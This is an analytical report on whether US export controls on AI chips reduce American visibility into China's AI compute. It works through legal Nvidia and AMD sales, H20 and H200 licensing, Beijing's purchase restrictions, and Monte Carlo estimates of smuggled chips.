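# Do chip export controls reduce US visibility into Chinese AI compute?

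## What is the claim, and what would it mean to see China's AI compute?

AI compute is the computing power of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the advanced chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China to slow Chinese progress in AI. Chinese firms still get compute by buying chips that remain legal, buying smuggled chips, ordering from Chinese designers such as Huawei, and renting chips in other countries.

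Some argue that chip export controls have reduced what Washington knows about China's AI compute, because sales that anyone could estimate from company accounts gave way to compute that is much harder to count. Others argue that the controls came with licences, investigations and chip tracking, which give Washington information it never got from an open market.

### Counting chips in a common unit

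A bare number of chips means little, because the fastest chip on the market does many times the work of an older one. Analysts therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, a short format that makes AI calculations faster. By this measure, an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, counts as about 0.32 H100 equivalents (H100e), Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.77 and Nvidia's B200 as about 2.5. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15, so a shipment of 1,000 adds 150 H100e to the total.

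The H20 is also the chip that the unit measures worst. Training a model takes a lot of arithmetic, but running a finished model (inference) often depends more on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which is a strength of the H20. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 large AI systems worldwide, notes that the H20 keeps up with the H100 on certain inference work with a seventh of the arithmetic speed. The same study warns that the H100e has no standard definition, and in places it uses 16-bit speeds instead. Chinese chips may also run below their rated speed because their software is immature. Analysts could therefore start from the same count of China's chips and reach different estimates of its compute.

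### The controls since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, issued the first rules in October 2022. They set one limit on total processing performance (TPP, a chip's speed adjusted for the length of the numbers it handles) and another on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose links ran at 400 and 300 gigabytes per second to stay under the limit of 600, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the think tank CSIS. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, extended the controls to chips with a TPP as low as 1,600, down from 4,800, and added a test of performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then made the H20, which Chinese firms could buy until BIS restricted it in April 2025. On 13 January 2026 BIS loosened its policy on the H200, a chip perhaps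 six times as powerful as the H20, from a presumption that it would refuse a licence to case-by-case review (Tang and Tran 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). By May 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a revised Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control authority to cloud computing, and so to rented chips (Carnegie Endowment 2026).

Each rule affected different chips, and some tightened restrictions while others loosened them, so there is no single "before" and "after" to compare.

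### Four channels and four questions

ChinaTalk adds up four channels: chips bought legally from foreign suppliers, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips, and chips abroad that Chinese firms use remotely. Smuggling often works by diversion, in which a permitted buyer in a third country receives the chips and passes them on to a prohibited one. Remote access requires no shipment to China because, as the Carnegie Endowment explains, a cloud customer can rent a chip's computing power from anywhere. ChinaTalk's central estimates put rented and Chinese-made compute at roughly a million H100e each, and legal purchases and smuggling at under half a million each.

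The phrase "China's compute" is ambiguous because Chinese laboratories can rent chips that are located abroad and may belong to foreign companies. Whether to count these chips depends on whether the total is meant to measure the compute Chinese firms can use or the compute physically located in China.

Visibility is how precisely an observer can tell how many chips China has, where they are, who owns them and what they are used for. An observer can know one of these well and the others badly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites an estimate of about a million H20s sold to China, all of them legally, but its dataset places none of them at a known site. The dataset omits 30,000 that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek probably owns, because it was unclear whether they were in one place. Public estimates credited ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, with 310,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation at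 the end of 2024, but the dataset located about 8,000. Legal sales show fairly well how many chips China has and partly who owns them, but almost nothing about where they are or what they are used for, so there is a limit to how much visibility the loss of such sales can have removed.

Visibility also depends on who is looking. Public analysts can learn a surprising amount from company accounts, trade records, court papers and the press. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The US government can read all of those sources and also has licence applications, subpoenas, intelligence and end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that an exported item is where the buyer declared it to be. How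 much it has learned from classified sources is unknown, and ChinaTalk can only hope that Washington secretly keeps a credible estimate. Almost all the available evidence about uncertainty concerns public analysts, so it sets only an upper limit on the government's uncertainty.

### The argument and its three conditions

Set out in order, the argument that the controls reduced visibility runs as follows.

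1. Before October 2022 Chinese firms bought their best AI chips from American companies, and outsiders could estimate the number from those companies' accounts.
2. The controls blocked those sales, and the demand went to smugglers, Chinese manufacturers and foreign data centres.
3. Nobody can count what comes through those channels as precisely.
4. So the United States knows less about China's compute than it would have known without the controls.

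The last step compares the present with a world without export controls, and it requires three conditions. Demand must have moved to a channel where it is harder to count, it must have moved because of the controls, and the US must have lost more knowledge as a result than it gains from licensing and enforcement. Several authors have made parts of this argument, but none has put them together, and most are writing about something other than visibility.

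The best-supported part of the claim is that demand moves. Tang and Tran argue that limiting one channel can push buyers into another, sometimes in unexpected ways. If cloud access tightened, for example, firms might return to buying hardware, increasing the pressure towards grey markets and smuggling. ChinaTalk similarly argues that restricting the H20 removed a legal supply of inference chips and gave firms more reason to smuggle. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues that a ban strengthens China's economic incentive to improve its own chips, and therefore urges Washington to let Nvidia and AMD sell fairly capable chips there.

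When a firm switches from Nvidia to Huawei, its compute becomes somewhat harder to count, and when it switches to smuggled chips, much harder. ChinaTalk is most confident in its figure for legal purchases. It trusts its figure for Chinese production, which draws on the manufacturers' own reports, more than its figures for smuggled or rented chips, and it calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties". The think tank CNAS (2025) could only estimate that smuggling supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of the training compute that China acquired in 2024.

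China's AI compute was also harder to measure before the controls than the first step of the argument implies. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, and ChinaTalk's estimate of how many went to China before the controls is among the least certain of its figures for legal sales. ChinaTalk is more confident about the later models, which Nvidia designed only for China because of the controls. While those models were on sale, the controls made legal purchases easier to count.

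Visibility could also fall even if the channels stayed the same, because owners became more secretive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* raises this possibility and comes closer than the other works to stating the argument. According to the paper, announcements of Chinese supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s often led to US sanctions. BIS put the manufacturer Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national computing centres on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. In 2022, China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the public ranking of supercomputers. The chip controls may then have given owners, particularly those with smuggled chips, another reason to keep quiet.

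The same study found little sign that the secrecy had hurt its own data. From the end of 2020 to the end of 2024, its dataset captured 10 to 20 per cent of China's 16-bit computing power, as estimated by the market-research firm IDC, with no decline after the controls. The number of Chinese systems it added each year fell in 2021 and 2022, largely before the controls began, and rose again in 2024. This is evidence against the argument, but if IDC's total also misses hidden chips, the share would stay level however many there were.

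What would have happened without the controls is much less settled. Tang and Tran report that Beijing has approved some imports of foreign chips only if the buyer also takes a minimum quantity of Chinese ones, and has warned firms against foreign chips unless strictly necessary. Beijing was thus pushing its own firms off American hardware when Washington was prepared to sell it. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* goes further and calls the view that the controls accelerated China's chip industry "exactly backward". If it is right, analysts would have had most of the same difficulty counting Huawei's output without the controls.

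Some AI compute is hard to see because companies own it, and this is true outside China too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to more than 80 per cent in 2025, and companies publish less than government laboratories do. The dataset contains none of Apple's reported chips and under 4 per cent of those Google makes for itself. Export controls don't explain these gaps, and Chinese technology firms would presumably have disclosed just as little if they had been free to buy any chips they wanted.

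### The opposing claim

The case that controls increase visibility can be put in steps of its own.

1. In an open market nobody has to tell the government who receives a chip or where it goes next.
2. Controls oblige sellers to ask permission and name the buyer, and they give investigators grounds to pursue chips that go astray.
3. The resulting records bear on where chips are, who owns them and what they do, which sales figures hardly touch.
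4. So the United States knows more than it would have known without the controls.

This position has more open advocates. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that sellers of high-end chips apply for a licence that identifies the chips, their recipient and any intended transfers, so that the government can "track every AI chip". CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* notes that rules issued in January 2025 would give BIS "more visibility" of chip factories' customers. (Washington scrapped the diffusion framework that May.) The H200 licences of 2026 require know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which the seller establishes who a buyer really is and who will use the chips.

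Rented chips may be the easiest to monitor, given the right rules. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, told BIS that cloud services allow more flexible and precise control than exports of physical chips. Tang and Tran explain that this is because providers already meter each customer's usage for billing and can in principle cut a customer off at once. A seller has no comparable way to monitor or disable a chip in a Shenzhen warehouse. On this view, a shift from buying chips to renting them could increase US visibility, provided that the data centre belongs to a company that must comply with US rules.

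Enforcing export controls produces records, such as indictments for smuggling, that would not exist without a prohibition. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) drew its firmest evidence on smuggling from indictments and investigative reporting. Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments whose cooperation a monitoring scheme would need. They also acknowledge that wider controls might speed up China's own chip supply, which would work against this benefit.

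Much of this describes what controls could reveal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls assume that end use can be verified after the sale and that diversion through third countries can be detected, but provide no way to do either. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit compliance with the H200 conditions once the chips are in China, where buyers can redirect them and shell companies can hide the real user. Licences can show where China's compute is only if BIS grants them, because a regime that refuses nearly every application records who wanted chips but very little about chips that arrived.

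### Watching and cutting off

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers a theory of this tension, developed for banks and the internet. It observes that global networks tend to run through a few heavily connected hubs, many of them in the United States. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others the use of it (the "chokepoint effect").

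Their main case is SWIFT, the Brussels-based cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. An international anti-money-laundering body asked for its records in 1992, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to make SWIFT hand over data, which it used to trace the financing of terrorism. It was helped by SWIFT keeping a duplicate of its records in Virginia. In 2012 SWIFT was used as a chokepoint when the European Union, under American pressure, barred it from serving listed Iranian banks. SWIFT disconnected them, and Iran made readmission a priority in the negotiations over its nuclear programme.

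Two of Farrell and Newman's statements together imply that cutting others off from a network can reduce a state's ability to watch them, though they never say so outright. They argue that the more a state exploits its position in a network, the more others will act in ways that could weaken the network, by leaving it or building an alternative. They also say that states less integrated into the world economy are less exposed to information gathering. They expect the network to weaken slowly, because members stay as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

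The SWIFT case gives the claim only modest support. In a review published in 2017, five years after the Iranian disconnection, the European Commission still judged the American tracking programme an efficient instrument, so using the chokepoint against one country had not ended US visibility in general. But messages from the disconnected banks must have stopped. That narrow loss resembles a blocked chip sale, which does not appear in Nvidia's accounts whether or not the buyer finds chips elsewhere.

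Chip sales provide less continuing information than payments do. A bank sends a message through SWIFT with every transaction, so SWIFT keeps receiving information about the bank. A chip sale produces one record, on the day of the sale, and the seller may hear nothing more. Washington therefore gave up little visibility when it blocked chip sales. Renting computing power from an American cloud company is much closer to the SWIFT model, and Farrell and Newman count cloud providers among the internet's central hubs. If their theory predicts a serious loss of visibility anywhere, it is where restrictions drive Chinese customers from those companies to providers outside American reach.

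Farrell and Newman also bear on whether China would have changed course anyway. They report that Washington's 2018 decision to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, appears to have prompted Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. China's drive for self-sufficiency therefore began before the AI chip controls, though the ZTE cutoff seems to have contributed to it.

Tang and Tran come closest to applying the idea to AI chips. They write that controls meant to manage risk may shorten the period of interdependence that gives the controls their leverage. Their argument is about influence, but one of their reasons also applies to information. Tighter customer checks make a foreign government more afraid of espionage and give it a motive to rely on its own compute. Monitoring would then drive the customer away even if nobody cut off its access.

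### What visibility is for

A count of China's compute has three main uses, each requiring different information. To judge the controls, US officials need the total and its trend. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about access to computing power, not semiconductors as such, and ChinaTalk adds that without a credible number, any judgment of the controls is guesswork. To anticipate a rival, it is more useful to know which firms have the chips and whether they are training new models or serving old ones. Verifying an AI agreement requires far more detail. Scher and Thiergart treat locating the chips as a prerequisite for checking their use, and they warn that developers can spread one large training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. An estimate that is right to within a factor of two may be good enough to judge a trade policy, but a great many such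 sites would fit within its margin of error.

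## What do company and trade records show about legal purchases?

Legal purchases are the easiest part of China's AI compute to count, because there are very few sellers and they are listed companies that have to publish their revenue every quarter. ChinaTalk attributes nearly all of China's legal foreign compute to Nvidia and a little to AMD. Google and Amazon mostly keep their AI chips for their own cloud platforms, and Intel's Gaudi chips have no confirmed Chinese buyer.

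### From revenue to chips

Chipmakers report revenue by region and by broad product line, but they rarely report how many of each chip they sold. Analysts therefore estimate the revenue from one chip in one country and divide it by an average price:

number of chips = revenue from the chip ÷ average price

They then convert the result to H100e.

In August 2025 Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s to China in a single quarter, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia does not publish its prices, but at an assumed $12,000 each, $5 billion would buy about 417,000 chips. At 0.15 H100e per chip, they would add about 62,000 H100e to China's total. A price of $10,000 would raise the result to 75,000 H100e and a price of $15,000 would lower it to 50,000, so an analyst who knows the revenue exactly can still be wrong by a fifth.

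Multiplying a chip count by the price per chip and comparing the result with revenue gives a rough check on the count. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite estimates that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024. At $12,000 each, those chips would have cost $12 billion. Nvidia billed customers in China for $17.1 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*. That sum also covers gaming cards and other products, so a million AI chips is plausible.

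### The tally by model

In April 2026 ChinaTalk added up China's legal purchases model by model, mostly from data compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

| Chip | When China could buy it | Number of chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | Before October 2022 | 3,000 | 0.19 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
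| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | After October 2023 | 32,500 | 0.66 | 22,000 |
| Total | | 1,966,000 | | 463,000 |

ChinaTalk estimates a 90% chance that the total is between 395,000 and 570,000 H100e. The H20 makes up three-quarters of the chips but only half of the H100e. ChinaTalk left out all H200 orders because nobody could confirm at the time that any would go through.

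The least certain figures are for the A100 and the MI250X, the only chips in the table that China bought before the controls. An analyst has to estimate both worldwide sales of these chips and China's share of them. If Nvidia had sold a million A100s, for example, raising China's assumed share from 15 to 20 per cent would add 50,000 chips to the estimate. ChinaTalk attributes most of the width of its interval to the A100. The A100 can't account for all of it, because the bottom of the interval is 68,000 H100e below the central figure and all the A100s together come to only 62,000 H100e.

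### How the first controls improved the count

Nvidia designed some chips, such as the A800, for China alone, so an analyst who could estimate total sales of one of these chips no longer had to estimate China's share. Chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with the export controls account for 86 per cent of the computing power in ChinaTalk's tally, measured in H100 equivalents.

Without the controls, Chinese firms would presumably have bought H100s instead. Nvidia sold the H100 worldwide, as it had the A100, so analysts would have faced the same problem again, and it would have affected far more compute.

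The controls also led Nvidia to publish figures it would otherwise have had little reason to release. Nvidia does not normally report revenue by model, but when BIS began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025, it had to tell investors about a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It has since reported its sales of restricted chips to China for most quarters, either exactly or as an upper limit, so analysts can follow one product in one country from quarter to quarter.

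Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, but not every H20 goes there. For the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China but about $650 million in unrestricted sales from its H20 stock. Those chips presumably went to a buyer in another country, and an analyst who assumed that every H20 was in China would have counted them as Chinese compute.

### Where the invoice goes and where the chips go

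Until late 2025, Nvidia sorted its regional revenue by billing address. On that basis, Singapore looked like a bigger market than China in the fiscal year to January 2025, with $23.7 billion against $17.1 billion. In the quarter to July 2025, the Singapore figure was $10.1 billion, more than a fifth of Nvidia's revenue, but Nvidia said in its stock filing that products billed there are "almost always shipped elsewhere" (Fortune, 2025). Many companies handle their invoices in Singapore, so the figure is poor evidence of how many chips are there or how many went on to China.

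Nvidia then began to sort revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and recalculated earlier years. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), a note to its annual report, puts revenue from China for the year to January 2025 at $25.0 billion, 46 per cent more than under the old method for the same sales. Chinese companies had evidently been paying for a lot of equipment through offices abroad. The change also weakens the check on the million chips, since the revenue that could have paid for them is now much larger.

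The new method shows more clearly who bought Nvidia's products but less clearly where they are. Nvidia (2026) reports that customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong spent $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026. Shipments to China of its Hopper data-centre products, the generation that includes the H200, made up less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue that quarter, or under $890 million. Gaming and workstation products are unlikely to account for the other $7 billion, because Nvidia's entire non-data-centre business brought in only $7.2 billion worldwide. The remainder may include networking equipment, chips for Chinese-owned data centres abroad, and components that Chinese manufacturers build into servers for foreign customers. Nvidia warns only that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the headquarters.

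Taiwanese buyers cause a similar difficulty, because many assemble servers for other companies. Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese companies in the year to January 2026 came from end customers in the United States and Europe. It does not break down the other 24 per cent, which could include sales to end customers in Taiwan, China and other Asian countries.

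Sales records also don't show how many chips still work. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out, and the oldest A100s are now about six years old. Buyers can resell their chips, so even a perfect sales record would identify the first owner but not necessarily the current one.

### What customs data could add

Customs statistics record goods that cross a border, which may avoid the billing problem, but they sort those goods by physical type. The international system of customs codes puts processors of every kind, from phone chips to AI accelerators, under one heading. A chip already mounted on a board or inside a server falls under the headings for computer parts or computers. A sudden rise in the value of China's server imports might therefore come from AI machines, ordinary office servers or higher prices.

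The shipping route also affects what trade records show. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the US licences require an inspection in the United States before the chips go to a Chinese customer. Taiwan would therefore record them as exports to the United States, with no sign that they were meant for China. Hong Kong is a separate customs territory, so chips in a warehouse there would not count as imports to mainland China, although Nvidia reports the two as one region. Chinese import data could in principle help analysts distinguish chips that reached the mainland from those that stopped in Hong Kong, if the product codes were specific enough to identify them.

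Customs records are more useful when they list individual shipments with a product description, as in C4ADS's work on smuggling. For legal purchases, analysts can best use monthly totals to check the timing of a change they already know about from company accounts.

### The H20 after April 2025

The best period for counting legal purchases ended in April 2025, when the US began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 sales to China. Those sales stopped, and for the next few months the US requirement was clearly the reason. Blablová and Rahman note that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person before the company announced in July that it would get licences. The US government issued them in August.

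Nvidia sold very few chips to China under the August licences. It had thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s there in one quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were about $50 million, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*, and Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's data-centre chip sales to China were "essentially nil". In its annual report, Nvidia put its total revenue under the licences at about $60 million, which is about 5,000 chips, or 750 H100e, at the assumed price of $12,000 per chip.

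Washington had licensed only certain products for certain customers, which may have limited these sales somewhat, but those restrictions can't easily explain a shortfall of more than 95 per cent. The most likely cause is Beijing, which had warned its companies against foreign chips unless they were strictly necessary, as Tang and Tran reported.

### How many H200s has China received?

The evidence that Beijing limited purchases is much better for the H200. Washington granted a first licence in February 2026 for what Nvidia called small amounts, and by May it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia said in its filing for the quarter to July that the Chinese government had restricted the sales and that the company could not sell all the chips it had licences for. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*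 (2026), a Reuters story, recounts a July report that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total, but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference.

The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reported that the first H200s reached China in the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China in its forecast for the following quarter. But it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there that quarter, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and gave no reason.

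Nvidia has not published how many chips it sold, but its revenue for the two quarters, less than $3.3 billion in total, limits the possible number. A Chinese university's tender result of 21 October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, a little over $60,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). If Nvidia received that much per chip, it sold at most about 50,000. The tender price probably includes a large reseller mark-up, and if Nvidia received only half as much, the limit would be about 100,000. These limits are fairly consistent with AsiaOne's report that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. An H200 has roughly the arithmetic speed of an H100, so the deliveries would raise ChinaTalk's total from 463,000 to between 510,000 and 560,000 H100e.

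AsiaOne's sources said about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. Even at $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $18 billion, more than five times what Nvidia reported for all its licensed sales. Nvidia may still own them or may not yet have booked the sales, other sellers may have brought some of them in, or the figure may be far too high, since it comes from only two unnamed people. An August headline in Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, supports the general picture that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, but it doesn't confirm the number. The public evidence on H200s for late 2026 differs by a factor of six or more depending on whether the chips in Hong Kong are counted.

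### What Washington stopped and what Beijing stopped

Under one forecast for 2026, legally imported H200s would supply about 60 per cent of the compute China acquired that year, excluding rented chips. Huawei's chips would supply about 25 per cent, and the rest would come from chips smuggled or made illegally abroad. The forecast total was equivalent to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 by Blablová and Rahman's 16-bit figures. The H200 share was therefore roughly 485,000 chips. By late October China had received perhaps a tenth to a fifth of those H200s. If the other channels delivered their forecast amounts, legal H200s would have made up only 13 to 24 per cent of the total.

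A lack of American supply does not seem to explain the gap. If the Hong Kong figure is roughly right, there were enough H200s near the mainland to meet the whole forecast, and they would add more compute than all the legal purchases in ChinaTalk's tally. Buyers also still wanted the chips. AsiaOne reported that the price of a server with eight H200s on the unofficial market had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. Nvidia did write off $0.4 billion of H200 stock and commitments because of weak demand, but that demand reflected what Chinese firms could order with Beijing's permission. The American charge of 25 per cent on each chip probably made little difference to buyers, since Nvidia has had to absorb it.

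The US government stopped sales of the A100 to China in 2022, of the A800 and H800 in 2023, and of the H20 from April to August 2025. It still bars Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and its licences cap H200 sales. The Chinese government probably caused most of the shortfall in H20 sales after August 2025 and in H200 sales in 2026, when Nvidia could not sell as many as the US cap allowed. Either government could have caused the November halt.

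At least for the period since August 2025, this weakens the claim that the controls stopped legal purchases, which are the easiest to count. It does not refute the claim, because Beijing says it worries about depending on American technology, and three years of American restrictions must have made that worry more reasonable.

Legal purchases may also be moving to products that fewer analysts watch. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Nvidia reports its RTX workstation cards in its graphics segment, apart from its main AI products, so an analyst who followed only its data-centre revenue could miss the order. If each card had even 0.1 H100e of computing power, the order would total 300,000 H100e, more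 than all the H20s that China bought.

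## How well can smuggled chips be counted?

To estimate how many chips are smuggled into China, analysts start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered and try to work out how much smuggling those cases miss. They can't work from revenue, because smugglers don't publish accounts. The most detailed attempt is Epoch AI's report of April 2026, which estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's compute at the central estimate and more than half at the top of the interval.

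### How the simulation works

Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, a way to calculate with numbers that aren't known exactly. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how many smuggled chips Chinese dealers sell each year, but has only rough ranges for the number of dealers and the sales of each. A computer picks a random value from each range, say 60 dealers and 900 chips per dealer, and multiplies them to get 54,000 chips. On the next run it might pick 110 dealers and 3,000 chips and get 330,000. ChinaTalk's simulation did this 200,000 times. When the results are sorted by size, the median is the middle one, and the 90% interval is the range left after removing the lowest and highest 5 per cent.

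The simulation shows how much uncertainty in the inputs affects the result, but it doesn't improve the inputs. If the range for the number of dealers is a guess, the final interval is also a guess, no matter how many times the simulation is run.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One estimate covers chips that leave the legitimate supply chain for China (diversion), and the other covers chips that change hands on the unofficial market inside China (resale). Every smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so in theory the two totals should be the same.

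### From alleged cases to a total

The diversion calculation comes down to one formula:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Alleged compute is the best documented of the three. Epoch AI listed 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the H100e total. In one, US prosecutors have charged people at Supermicro, an American server maker, in connection with $2.5 billion of servers that went to a front company. Those servers come to about 141,000 H100e. Epoch AI counts another 111,000 H100e from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, because Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of the chips Megaspeed had imported. The other ten cases range from a college student's six A100s to about 10,000 H100s, and together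 they add about 30,000 H100e.

Most of these allegations have not been proved in court, and a chip can go missing without ending up in China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces $510 million of servers, a fifth of the total, to China, although prosecutors say the front company could not have stored or used everything it bought. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, makes a similar point about the Bangkok firm that reportedly received the servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

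Epoch AI allows for these doubts by assuming that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers reached China, and anything from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also assumes that the reports are about 80 per cent accurate overall. Taking the middle of each range gives a rough idea of the effect:

(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 150,000 H100e

About half of the alleged compute is therefore gone before the calculation reaches its most uncertain step.

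### The detection rate

Nobody knows what share of smuggling the known cases represent. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%. The table changes only this share.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if all 282,000 H100e reached China | Total if about 150,000 H100e did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 600,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

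The same evidence supports totals that differ by a factor of eight. The last column is also very close to the result of Epoch AI's full diversion simulation, which has a median of 530,000 H100e and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Doubt about the detection rate could produce almost all of that width without any help from doubts about the cases themselves. (A note to the report gives the top of the range as 60 per cent, not 80, which would raise the bottom row to 470,000 and 250,000.)

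Epoch AI based its 25 per cent detection rate for smuggled chips partly on estimates that investigators detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can find earlier shipments in the records. That is reasonable, but tax authorities can audit taxpayers at random to learn what their ordinary investigations miss. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed random inspections of exported chips, which would provide the same kind of check. Without one, the detection rate for chips rests on comparisons with other crimes.

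Seizures don't help much in counting smuggled chips either. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If smuggled compute costs about as much per H100e as the Supermicro servers did, Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 comes to about $8.5 billion, and the Malaysian shipment would be about half a day's worth of smuggling at that rate.

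A single average detection rate also works poorly for a total that depends so heavily on two cases. If the Supermicro case had gone undetected, the alleged total would have been half as large. An analyst who still assumed 25 per cent detection would have estimated half as much smuggling, even though the same chips would have been in China.

A new smuggling case doesn't by itself show whether the estimate should rise. If analysts assume that a fixed 25 per cent of smuggled chips are detected, each newly discovered chip adds four to the estimate, because they assume that three more remain hidden. But if investigators have instead found a larger share of an unchanged total, the estimate should stay the same.

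In spring 2026, the Supermicro news raised ChinaTalk's simulated median for chips smuggled in 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The chips had already moved, so the increase reflected new information, not new smuggling. ChinaTalk also raised the lower limit of its range, which makes sense because a case that large rules out some of the low totals that had seemed possible. Still, the size of the increase shows how loosely the earlier evidence had constrained the estimate, and ChinaTalk itself warns that "every new data point can wildly alter the estimate".

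### Counting dealers in China

The resale calculation avoids the detection rate and uses a different formula:

smuggled chips = number of dealers × chips sold per dealer ÷ share of chips that pass through dealers

Dealers are easier to find than smugglers because they need customers and selling these chips is not illegal in China. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and contacted 25 of them. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11.

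Epoch AI's range for 2024, 38 to 150 dealers, comes from a CNAS paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). Grunewald and Fist started from about 70 dealers and allowed for the true number being half or double that. Some shops may have nothing to sell, one dealer may run several shops, and the biggest dealers may not advertise. For 2025, when journalists published less about the number of dealers, Epoch AI widened the range to 20 to 200.

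Sales per dealer are much less certain. Grunewald and Fist assumed 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or roughly 200 to 12,000 a year. The lowest values for both inputs give a total market of fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and the highest give 1.8 million. The geometric means of the two ranges, about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips per dealer, give 117,000.

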